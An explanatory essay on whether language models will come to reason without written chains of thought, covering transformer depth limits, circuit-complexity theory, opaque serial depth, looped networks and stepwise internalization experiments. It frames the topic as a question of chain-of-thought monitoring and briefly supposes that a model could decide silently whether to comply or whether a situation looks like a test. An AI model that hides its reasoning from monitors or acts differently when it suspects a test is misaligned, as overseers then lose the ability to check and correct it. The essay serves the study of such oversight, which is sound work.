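# Will AI models stop needing written chains of thought? Distillation, capability growth and unwritten reasoning

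## What it means for a model to absorb reasoning it used to write out

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text in which a language model works through a problem step by step before it gives its final answer. Around 2022, researchers noticed that models did far better on hard problems when asked to write out their steps. Ge and Liao (2026), in *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?*, recall accuracy on a math problem going from around 20% to over 80%. Developers have since built reasoning models, which they train to write at length before answering, and the strongest systems of 2026 get their best results on hard problems that way. It is an open question how long models will need to do this. A later model might solve the same problems with no written steps. This change, called internalization, could happen because the later model trained on an earlier model's written reasoning or because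 it is more capable in general.

People who oversee AI systems read chains of thought to see how a model reached its answer and whether it was planning something it should not. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, calls this text the most informative monitoring signal available today. If a model can do the same work without writing it out, overseers can no longer read its reasoning, whether or not the model is hiding anything.

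### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all leading models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers in a fixed order. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP layers ("multi-layer perceptrons", collections of simple artificial neurons) process the information within each position (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass and produces one token.

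The number of layers does not change with the difficulty of the question. Suppose a network has 80 layers and needs 70 of them to compute an intermediate result. That leaves ten for everything that depends on the result. Running the network again does not help by itself. Each new token position can use what the network computed at earlier positions, but layer 5 can only use the output of layer 4, so it cannot use a result that first appeared at layer 70.

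A model can avoid this limit by writing the number down. The next pass then takes it in at the first layer and has all 80 layers for the next step. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of thought as working memory because, in a transformer, it is the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones. A model that writes a thousand tokens can therefore carry out a far longer series of dependent steps than one that must answer at once, and theorists have worked out fairly precisely what the second model cannot do.

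### Where the abilities come from

In pretraining, an optimization program adjusts a network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, so that it gradually gets better at predicting each next token in an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as math problems with known results or code that must pass tests, and the program makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely. Developers of reasoning models mostly reward only the final answer, so the model ends up writing whatever steps help it get the answer right.

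Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another model or of a slower procedure, such as a search through many possible moves. Those outputs can be answers alone or reasoning traces, which are recorded chains of thought. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in a footnote to *An Alien Mind* (2026) that preventing distillation was a secondary reason for hiding the chain of thought of o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model.

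A model trained on full traces first learns to write full traces, so it is not obvious why any of this should make written steps unnecessary. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) gives an example with multiplication. Some of the training examples contained the question, the steps of the grade-school method and the answer, and the rest contained only the question and answer. When every example showed the steps, models quickly learned to multiply correctly by writing them out. When few did, accuracy stayed close to 0% throughout next-token training, so the models did not learn to answer directly from examples that mostly gave only the answer.

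Large models trained on far more text can evidently learn to reason without a written chain of thought (CoT) by some means other than copying traces. Pachocki writes that with better pretraining, OpenAI's models have become much smarter even when they use no verbalized reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, also from OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) find that reasoning without CoT improves with lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) and with some changes to the architecture.

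### 47 × 23, with steps and without

A model that writes its steps might produce this:

47 × 20 = 940
47 × 3 = 141
940 + 141 = 1081

Each line is easy, and each result is sitting in the text when the model needs it.

If a model can't write out the steps, its first token is already part of the answer. A model that answers 47 × 23 one digit at a time has to start with the 1 in the thousands place, and to get that digit reliably it must do more or less the whole calculation in one pass. The ones column is 7 × 3 = 21, which gives the digit 1 and a carry of 2. The tens column is 4 × 3 + 7 × 2 = 26, and the carry makes it 28, which gives the digit 8 and another carry of 2. The hundreds column is 4 × 2 = 8, and the carry makes it 10, which gives the digit 0 and a carry of 1 that becomes the thousands digit.

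If two numbers have digits a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …, counting from the right, then column k in their multiplication is the sum of all products aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k, plus the carry from column k − 1. A network can compute the products in parallel in the same layers because they don't depend on each other, but each carry depends on the one before it. This is why experimenters often have models write the answer backwards, ones digit first. Each pass then has to work out only one more column, and the digits already written partly serve as written steps.

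A model that immediately answers 23 × 47 with 1081 may have memorized the product. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a large model could have seen most of them in pretraining. There are 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, and memorizing one product doesn't help with the next. Similarly, if a model answers an exam question correctly without written reasoning, but the answer was in its training data, that is no evidence that it could do the same with a new question.

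The network may instead carry out a procedure inside its layers. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, computed 36 + 59. One pathway estimated the sum at roughly 92. A parallel pathway found the last digit using what amounts to a stored table entry, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the two pathways gave 95. This procedure also relies on memory, but only of the one-digit addition table.

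The same table entry also appeared in text that does not look like arithmetic. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the publication year, 1995, which is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers swapped in the entry for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998. A list of remembered sums would not produce these results. The evidence is limited because the tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published cases are the successes.

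Other models also do arithmetic without writing out the steps. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator inside a neural network* describes how Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, works out which month is six months after August in one forward pass. It turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts that back to February. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices, a bit like turning the hands of a clock.

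It is disputed whether transformers can compute products. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that they can only store them. Its argument is that an MLP layer computes a piecewise linear function, one made up of flat pieces, and a × b is not piecewise linear, so the model must memorize pairs during training, and its answers for new pairs are close to random. This argument is insufficient because the theorem behind it is about multiplying exactly over all real numbers. Multiplying whole numbers of a fixed length takes only a one-digit multiplication table, additions and carries, and a piecewise linear network can reproduce all of those exactly.

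*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) offers a counterexample. It examines a model that had learned to multiply long numbers without written steps, and finds that the model uses attention to store the products of pairs of digits and retrieve them when a column needs them. The model is computing the column sum described above in its activations (the numbers inside the network during a pass). Ordinary training usually fails to find this solution, even though the layers can hold it. The team got another model to learn it by adding a training signal that made the model track the running sum.

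The last possibility is that the network gets more computation per token. Developers can add layers, or run some layers several times before the network emits a token. A network that repeats layers this way is called a looped transformer, or a network with recurrent depth. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies one open model family, Ouro, in which researchers can set the number of loops. According to *Caution*, an opinion column in Mint, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth too.

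Extra layers can give a transformer room to carry out a procedure internally, but they don't guarantee that it learns the procedure. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) reports that, on multi-digit multiplication with the answer digits reversed, the baseline transformer scored 0% and a deeper one scored 8.7%. The deeper one scored 99.9% once its training data also held a larger proportion of simple problems, which taught it the procedure.

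A model that instantly answers 1081 may have learned a procedure or stored the answer. Only a procedure generalizes to new problems, and only up to the size at which its dependent steps still fit into the model's layers. Extra computation raises that limit. A single correct answer looks the same either way, so a test of internalization needs problems that the model cannot have seen before.

### Needing to write and tending to write

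Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do it. Chain of thought is necessary for a given model on a given task if the model fails the task when it is prevented from writing out its steps. Propensity is the model's tendency to write out its steps when it could do the task without them.

Whether a model needs a written chain of thought (CoT) depends on how low its success rate without one must be to count as failure. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) defines a CoT as necessary for an answer if the model would give that answer with a probability under 1% without one. Other researchers set the threshold at a 50% success rate. If a model can now solve a problem in 30% of attempts without writing, it no longer needs CoT for that problem by the first standard but still does by the second.

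Whether a task requires written reasoning also depends on the model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* finds that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons little, so one model may need to write out much more reasoning than another for the same task. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), which covers eleven models, concludes that measurements of this need in one model do not carry over to others.

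A task can stop needing CoT without anyone noticing. Suppose one model can compute 47 × 23 only by writing the three lines above, while its successor can answer correctly without them. Asked in the ordinary way, the successor may well write the same three lines, because its training rewarded correct answers and the lines never made its answers worse. The transcripts would be identical even though only the first model needed the text. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, note that some models verbalize reasoning they do not need. The written steps may also differ from the method the model used. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had reached its one-word answer of 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but its layers had not computed the sum that way.

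The length of a chain of thought also doesn't show whether the model needs it. A model that writes less than its predecessor may have internalized the missing steps, but Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) point out in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* that it may only have stopped sooner. Experimenters can test this directly with a no-CoT test, in which they prevent the model from writing out its reasoning and count its correct answers. Such tests probably underestimate what the model can do without written reasoning. Ward and colleagues warn that a model trained to reason at length isn't used to answering instantly, so it may do worse than it could.

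### A shrinking set or a shrinking share

The prediction that models will stop needing written reasoning could mean two things, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for the other.

As long as models keep improving at unwritten reasoning, fewer of the tasks that needed CoT for the best model of 2024 will still need it for the latest one. Korbak and colleagues expected this in 2025. But the fraction of people's current tasks that needs CoT can rise or fall, because people change what they ask for. Suppose a firm gives its model 100 tasks a month, of which 50 need written reasoning. A new model can do 20 of those 50 without it, so only 30 of the original tasks still need it. But the firm notices the improvement, drops 40 of its simple requests and adds 40 long jobs that need written reasoning and that it would never have tried before. Now 70 of its 100 tasks need written reasoning.

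Ward and colleagues estimate that the length of task models can do without CoT, measured by how long the task takes people, doubles about every 373 days. An earlier study of software tasks done with CoT found a doubling every 182 days. In a year, then, the length roughly doubles without CoT and roughly quadruples with it. The two trends come from different kinds of task, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the range of work models can do only by writing out their reasoning has been growing, even as they become able to do older tasks without it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* gives a reason to expect the share of tasks that need CoT to hold up in AI research, where the tasks people hand over become hard "almost by definition".

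Even when a model needs pages of written reasoning to finish a long task, that reasoning may leave out short decisions the model makes along the way. Ward and colleagues estimate that models can currently do up to about three minutes of human work without a written chain of thought. They think this might be enough for a model to decide whether to comply with an instruction, or whether a situation looks like a test.

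## What theory says a fixed-depth network can compute without writing

Complexity theory partly explains why a model can make some decisions in one forward pass and not others. Theorists treat the network as a circuit and study what it can compute as its input gets longer.

### A forward pass as a shallow circuit

A Boolean circuit consists of gates joined by wires that carry ones and zeros. An AND gate, for example, outputs a one only if all its inputs are ones. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps must happen one after another.

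TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve at some fixed depth, no matter how long the input is. The circuits may use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs a one if more than half of its inputs are ones, which lets the circuit count. A gate can have any number of inputs. The number of gates may grow with the input length n, but only polynomially, for example as n² or n³.

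Transformers fit this description well because a longer prompt adds positions that the network processes in parallel, but no extra layers. The basic theorem, which William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal published in 2023, is that a TC0 circuit can reproduce any single forward pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers. The theorem assumes that the text is at most polynomially long and that the numbers inside the network have about log n bits, just enough to identify a position in the text (He, Fan and colleagues, *Ceiling of a Task*, 2026). If the number of bits is fixed, the class shrinks to AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about transformers without CoT put them inside TC0.

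It is a textbook result that TC0 circuits can multiply numbers of any length. People work through the carries one at a time, but these circuits sum the columns in parallel and settle the carries in a fixed number of rounds. The number of steps in the method people use is therefore a poor guide to the depth a problem requires, and this theory gives no reason to think a network must write out a multiplication.

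### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the number of written steps affects what a transformer can compute. If the number of steps is proportional to the input length, the transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. If the number of steps can be any polynomial in the input length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

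The proof constructs a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, an idealized computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Each written token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To simulate the next step, the transformer adds up the recorded moves to find the machine's current position on the tape, then looks up the last symbol written there. It can therefore simulate t steps by writing t tokens. The transformer can't solve problems outside P, because an ordinary computer could run all of its forward passes in polynomial time.

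Other groups found the same effect in different settings. Feng and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that CoT lets a transformer solve a modular arithmetic problem that it probably can't solve otherwise. Li and colleagues (2024) assumed numbers with a fixed number of bits. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes their result as showing that CoT lets a network with a constant number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally many layers.

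Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, show that a transformer is still confined to TC0 if its chain of thought grows only logarithmically with input length. The same is true of a transformer given polynomially many filler tokens, meaningless text such as a count from 1 to 100. Filler gives the network more positions to compute in, but it doesn't carry results from late layers back to early ones.

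The theorems about what CoT makes possible are weaker than the theorems about limits in one respect, because they show only that suitable weights exist, and training might never find them. They also use an idealized form of attention and a slightly modified network.

### The conjecture behind the limits

Proving that a fixed-depth transformer can't solve a problem requires proving that the problem lies outside TC0, and nobody has done this for the problems that matter here. The usual candidates come from NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log n. NC1 contains all of TC0, because a tree of small gates about log n deep can replace a majority gate. Most theorists believe that NC1 also contains problems outside TC0. If they are wrong, some fixed depth is enough for every problem in NC1, including simulating any finite automaton.

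A proof seems far off. Theorists can't even rule out that TC0 circuits solve everything in NEXP, a class that includes far harder problems than these. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that no one has shown that any problem in NP needs more gates than a constant multiple of its input length when circuit depth is unlimited.

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which many results in complexity theory had assumed. ETH held that any algorithm needs exponential time to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of short logical conditions. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) describes the algorithms that refuted it as slightly subexponential.

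The limits on transformers don't depend on ETH, because they concern circuit depth, and a faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't make a circuit for another problem shallower. Faster algorithms could help prove the limits. *Extend the nontrivial-SAT frontier past ACC0∘THR*, an entry in a list of open problems, explains that an algorithm slightly faster than exhaustive search for finding an input that turns on a TC0 circuit of depth three would place certain problems outside TC0. The new 3-SAT algorithms don't appear to provide such an algorithm. Applying them would require translating the circuit into a 3-SAT instance, which adds at least one variable for each gate. A circuit with n inputs and n² gates becomes an instance with more than n² variables, and a slightly subexponential algorithm on n² variables is slower than trying all 2ⁿ inputs.

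No result announced by early December 2026 appears to settle the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1. But theorists had the same kind of reason for believing ETH, which was that decades of work had turned up no method that would refute it. That is a reason to be somewhat less sure that no clever shallow circuits exist.

### Eight shuffles in three rounds

Suppose someone shuffles five cups eight times, and a model has to work out where each cup ends up. Each shuffle is a permutation, a rule for rearranging the cups by position. Applying two permutations in a row gives another permutation. For example, if one shuffle swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2 and the next swaps those in positions 2 and 3, together they move the cup in position 1 to position 3, the one in position 2 to position 1, and the one in position 3 to position 2.

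The obvious way to combine eight shuffles is to combine the first two, then combine the result with the third, and so on. That takes seven steps, each of which has to wait for the one before. But the model can instead combine shuffles 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8 at the same time. That leaves four combined shuffles, which it reduces to two and then to one. This method also takes seven combinations, but only three rounds.

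Each extra round doubles the number of shuffles the network can combine, so 1,000 shuffles take 10 rounds and a million take 20. In general, n shuffles take log₂ n rounds, rounded up, so a network with a fixed number of layers runs out of layers when n is large enough. Composing permutations of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC1, so if TC0 is smaller than NC1, as conjectured, no cleverer method can do it at a fixed depth for every n.

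In practice, a network may run out only at lengths that nobody cares about. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper gives a construction with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. It works for any task that a finite automaton can do, including the shuffles. Eight shuffles take 17 layers. A network with 32 layers can handle 64 shuffles, and one with 80 layers can handle 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding.)

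Those numbers describe what a network could do with some choice of weights. Merrill and Sabharwal also tested what networks learn. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of permutations and measured how far into a sequence each stayed at least 95% accurate. That length doubled with roughly every 4.8 additional layers. Their fitted line gives about 23 permutations for 6 layers and about 310 for 24. The construction guarantees only 16 permutations for 24 layers, so it is not an upper limit. Making the network wider helped much less. With 6 layers, each doubling of the width added only about seven permutations.

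This was close to an ideal setting for learning the shortcut, because the networks trained only on this task and the training data gave the correct running result at every position. Language models that learn from ordinary text don't have these advantages.

The same paper applies the doubling idea to deciding whether a chain of links connects two points in a network, a problem closer to everyday reasoning. The transformer first finds all pairs of points joined by one link, then all pairs within two links of each other, then four, then eight. By the paper's formula, 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for 2.1 billion. But for n points, the construction also needs n³ blank tokens to work in. That is about 2 million tokens for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, so the 80-layer figure has no practical meaning.

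### When steps can't be combined in advance

To combine shuffles 5 to 8 before knowing the result of shuffles 1 to 4, the model must prepare for every possible result. This is easy with cups, because a cup can be in only five positions and the model needs one table entry for each.

Now suppose each step updates a memory of 1,000 bits, as a small computer program might. After step 4, the memory could be in any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, which is too many for a table to cover. Unless the steps have special structure, the model has to finish step 4 before starting step 5. Chains of factual questions could pose a milder version of this problem. To combine two lookups in advance, a network would need to store the combined answer for every person or place the earlier lookup might return.

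NC is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth grows like log n or a fixed power of it. Most theorists think that NC is smaller than P. If so, Merrill and Sabharwal point out, even a transformer whose depth grows this way can't solve the hardest problems in P, such as working out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) give planning as another example in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. If a similar conjecture holds, shallow circuits can't in general find the best plan when actions have partly random results. They suggest that a network with limited depth would therefore struggle to do much planning within one forward pass.

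Whether a task needs written steps therefore depends less on how many steps it has than on whether they can be combined. If they can, a few extra layers double the number of steps a network can handle, but if they can't, 20% more layers allow perhaps 20% more steps.

### Counting the depth of real models

The number of layers is a crude measure of serial computation, because one layer can contain far more of it than another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead use circuit depth. They define a network's depth as the smallest depth of any reasonably sized circuit that computes the same thing, where each gate adds or multiplies two numbers or applies a simple function to one number. Finding that minimum is too hard in general, but the depth of any such circuit is an upper bound.

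They illustrate the count on a tiny network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function to the result, for a depth of 2. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by weights (1), adds up the products in pairs (2) and applies its function (1), for another 4. The output does the same without the function, which adds 3 and brings the total to 9. Most of the depth of a large model comes from such sums. Adding up 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 10 rounds, as 1,000 shuffles do, because each round halves how many are left.

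Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path in this circuit that includes nothing a person could read. If written tokens count as readable, a transformer's opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass, no matter how many tokens it writes. A 1,000-token chain of thought makes the whole computation about 1,000 times as deep, but the information still has to pass through text after every forward pass.

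Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposes a version of the measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). Its gates can perform any operation on two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can often do the work of several of Google DeepMind's. For an ordinary transformer, Redwood gives this approximation:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ text length⌉ + 17)

Here the width is how many numbers represent each token. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and a maximum text length of 32,768 tokens. The formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. Redwood also did a detailed count, which came to 1,954. In 22 of the layers, attention covers only the latest 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 73. The other four cover the whole text and have a depth of 79 each. Choosing the output token adds 32.

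Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490 for the same model, and 11,662 for the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 62 layers. The two ways of counting differ by more than a factor of two, so a depth means little except when comparing models under the same rules. By Redwood's count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

A large depth also doesn't always mean much room for reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, gets 12,200 of its depth from a procedure that repeatedly rescales sets of 16 numbers without using learned weights. Redwood regards this contribution as a flaw in the measure. The measure also depends on a judgment about what counts as readable. Redwood counts written tokens as readable even if later training has made the text hard to follow, because it wants a measure developers can apply before they train a model.

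Depth has grown slowly. Redwood finds that in open models it rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. If frontier developers follow the same pattern and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will grow by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. If that growth comes from added layers, an 80-layer model would have a 97-layer successor a year later. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, the number of shuffles the model could handle would rise from 262,144 to 8.4 million, while on a task whose steps don't combine, the number of steps it could handle would rise by about a fifth.

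### Running the same layers again

Developers can also add depth by reusing layers, as in looped transformers. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, explains the method using Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026. It has 22 blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. An ordinary model would choose a token after block 22, but this one feeds that block's output back into block 1 and runs all 22 blocks again before choosing. The weights are the same on both passes, but the inputs differ, so the blocks compute something new. The network has the depth of a 44-block model with the block weights of a 22-block one.

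The loop partly removes the restriction that makes written steps useful, because block 5 can use a result from block 20 on the next pass. If block 5 stores a fact or part of a procedure, the network can apply it again, to a result it didn't have on the first pass.

Looping a model's blocks saves memory for weights but little else. According to Raschka, two passes through 22 blocks take about as much computation as one pass through 44, and the model must store as many intermediate results for later tokens. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass brought only small gains. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs through its 48 blocks four times, or 192 block applications per token.

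In some designs the number of loops can vary. Raschka describes a model with 3.5 billion parameters that has two initial blocks, four repeated blocks and two final blocks. A token goes through 36 block applications with 8 loops and 260 with 64 loops. The model stopped improving after about eight loops on a test of commonsense sentence completion, but it benefited from more on grade-school math and programming. In another study he covers, looping barely changed how much information a network could memorize but improved its performance on multi-step math.

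In Redwood's count, running the whole network k times before each token multiplies the opaque serial depth by k. If Gemma 3 1B ran through its layers four times, its depth would be about 7,700 instead of 1,954. But a developer could instead replace 120 separate layers with 60 that run twice, which leaves the depth the same. Looping, which GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses, matters to the extent that it makes a network deeper than it would otherwise be.

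A network that always loops four times still has a fixed depth, so it stays inside TC0. A looped network can go beyond TC0 only if the number of loops grows with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal describe a network with 8 repeated layers and 9 final ones that can simulate a finite automaton on input of any length n with the same weights, provided it runs the repeated layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times. For 1,000 shuffles, it needs 10 loops, or 89 layers. On tasks whose steps can't be combined, each loop replaces only one written token, so four loops replace very little of a chain of thought several thousand tokens long.

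Some designs would remove the limit almost entirely. In COCONUT, a method from Meta, the network feeds its final numbers from each pass directly into the next instead of choosing a token. A thousand such steps multiply the opaque serial depth by a thousand, to about 2 million for a network like Gemma 3 1B. Google's DiffusionGemma, which drafts many tokens at once and revises them over repeated passes, is harder to classify. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its opaque serial depth at 28.6 times that of a comparable ordinary model if people can't interpret what it passes from one revision to the next, and at 1.1 times if they can.

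### Problems of ordinary size

The limits from circuit theory all describe what happens as inputs grow without bound. For inputs up to any fixed length, a shallow network can solve every problem by storing a large enough table of answers. These theorems therefore cannot show that a given model must write out its work on a particular exam question.

The refutation of ETH shows that an asymptotic result may not matter at practical sizes. The new algorithms for 3-SAT are faster than exponential time in the limit, but *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that, for general 3-SAT, algorithms of this type gain nothing below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Limits on transformers could in principle also matter only for very large inputs. But the experiments with permutations suggest that some matter for short ones, since a network with 6 layers failed after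 a couple of dozen permutations.

The most general results on what training can change come from He and colleagues. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. They prove that a transformer whose chain of thought is erased or replaced with filler can't exceed this ceiling, however it was trained. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, the ceiling for combining long sequences of permutations of five objects is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 1 in 60 in the version they use. In their experiments, small transformers that learned to write the running result solved every length tested. Those that learned to answer directly did well on short sequences but fell to guessing on longer ones, and deeper networks stayed accurate up to greater lengths.

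We can't tell from the proof the length at which a given network must start to fail, because that depends on the network's depth and size. The limits for ordinary tasks are also unknown. He and colleagues also erased the chains of thought of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of competition math problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Those models therefore relied on what they had written, but the problems themselves may not require writing. The models had learned to solve them by writing, and a deeper or better-trained model might keep more of its accuracy.

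If the standard conjectures hold, then for some tasks that a model can do by writing, no weights would let a fixed-depth network give the right answer directly for inputs of every length. Distilling a model on millions of reasoning traces until it answers directly would not remove this limit. Redwood Research notes that training a network to fold several written steps into one forward pass adds nothing to its depth. The training can only teach the network to make better use of the layers it has. For example, it might learn to combine steps in pairs or store results that it used to work out.

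## Experiments that train written steps or search into the network

A network's depth limits what it can compute in one forward pass, but training may never bring it near that limit. Since 2023, several groups have tried to find out how close training can bring it. They take a procedure that a model can carry out in writing, such as long multiplication, and train the model to give the result without writing the steps first. Developers of game-playing programs have used a similar approach for longer, training networks to reproduce the results of search.

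### Deleting the steps a few at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, introduced a method called stepwise internalization, which several later experiments build on:

1. Train the model on problems with all the steps written out before the answer.
2. Delete the first few tokens of the steps from the training examples, and train the model further on the shortened examples.
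3. Repeat step 2 until no steps remain and the model goes straight from the problem to the answer.

Take 12 × 34. The written steps are the two partial products, 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, and the answer is their sum, 408. The researchers write every number backwards, so the model sees 21 × 43 and has to write 84 + 063, then 804. The steps take up six tokens, so deleting one token at a time gives these stages:

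| Stage | What the model must write after "2 1 × 4 3 =" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 6 | = 8 0 4 |

By stage 2, the text no longer includes the number 48. The model still needs 48 to get the sum right, so it has to compute that number inside its layers, but it can still write down 360 and read it back. By stage 6, it has to compute both products and their sum internally. No stage requires much more unwritten work than the one before.

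Training minimizes −log P(zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ, y | x), where x is the problem, z₁ to zₘ are the tokens of the steps, y is the answer and s is the number of tokens deleted so far. During training, s rises from 0 to m.

In the main multiplication experiments, Deng and colleagues deleted eight tokens of the written steps per epoch (one pass through the 808,000 training problems). The steps for multiplying two 9-digit numbers take 246 tokens, so deleting them all took 31 epochs. Training often collapsed because each deletion abruptly changed what the model had to produce. To counter this, the researchers reset the optimizer's running statistics at each deletion. About 2% of the time, they also deleted one or more tokens ahead of schedule to give the model early practice at the next stage.

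Training on 7-digit numbers failed if either remedy was left out or if 16 tokens were deleted per epoch. Deleting from the end of the steps instead of the beginning also worked much worse. The researchers suspect the model can spread the work of the early steps over all the positions of the problem, while the late steps depend on the early ones and leave it only a few positions to work in. Even with both remedies, two 9-digit runs that differed only in their random seed had different results, with one learning the task and the other failing.

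The model in these experiments was GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers and 117 million parameters. The table shows how often it got the whole product right:

| Training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits | 7 × 7 digits | 9 × 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Distilling a teacher's hidden states | 97% | 10% | – | – |
| Stepwise internalization | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
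| All steps written out | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second row shows an earlier method, from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023). It trains an extra network, the emulator, to predict the internal states of a teacher model that writes out its steps. The emulator's only input is the problem. Stepwise internalization is simpler, because it needs no teacher or emulator, and it works on much longer numbers. On 9-digit numbers, a model trained this way is 11 times as fast as one that writes out all its steps.

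Two facts help explain how 12 layers can replace 246 written tokens. The theoretical limits on depth don't rule out multiplying numbers of any length, and the model still runs 18 forward passes to write an 18-digit product.

When the numbers reached 11 digits, GPT-2 Small could no longer multiply them without writing any steps. With only some of the steps removed, it still got more than 70% of the products right and ran four times as fast as it did with the full written procedure.

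### Why training on answers alone fails

Bai and colleagues investigated why the same network can learn multiplication through stepwise internalization but not from answers alone. They trained a two-layer network from scratch on pairs of 4-digit numbers. It got 100% of new products right with stepwise internalization, and about 1% when trained on answers alone. A 12-layer network trained on answers alone did no better.

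The team then tracked how well the network predicted each digit during training. Trained on answers alone, it quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest. It never learned the four digits in between. The fourth digit from the right, for instance, depends on four products of digit pairs, plus a carry that depends on six more. A network that has learned only some of these products will usually get the digit wrong, so training probably does little to reinforce partial progress.

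When the steps are written out, the model has to predict each partial product, so it learns the products separately. It keeps computing them after the researchers delete them from the text. Bai and colleagues found evidence of this by using a simple linear formula to read the running column sum from the network's activations. The readout was far more accurate for the model that had learned stepwise than for the one trained on answers. The extra training signal for this sum, mentioned in the first section, brought a network to 99% accuracy without any written steps in its training data.

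Written steps therefore give a model somewhere to store intermediate results while it answers, and training on them teaches it which results to compute. A model that can answer without written steps may still have needed them in training. *SIM-CoT* (2025) applies the same idea to models that replace written steps with internal ones. It adds a training signal for each internal step, which makes training more stable. But these models still take their steps one after another, so the paper doesn't test whether a fixed number of layers can carry out all the steps.

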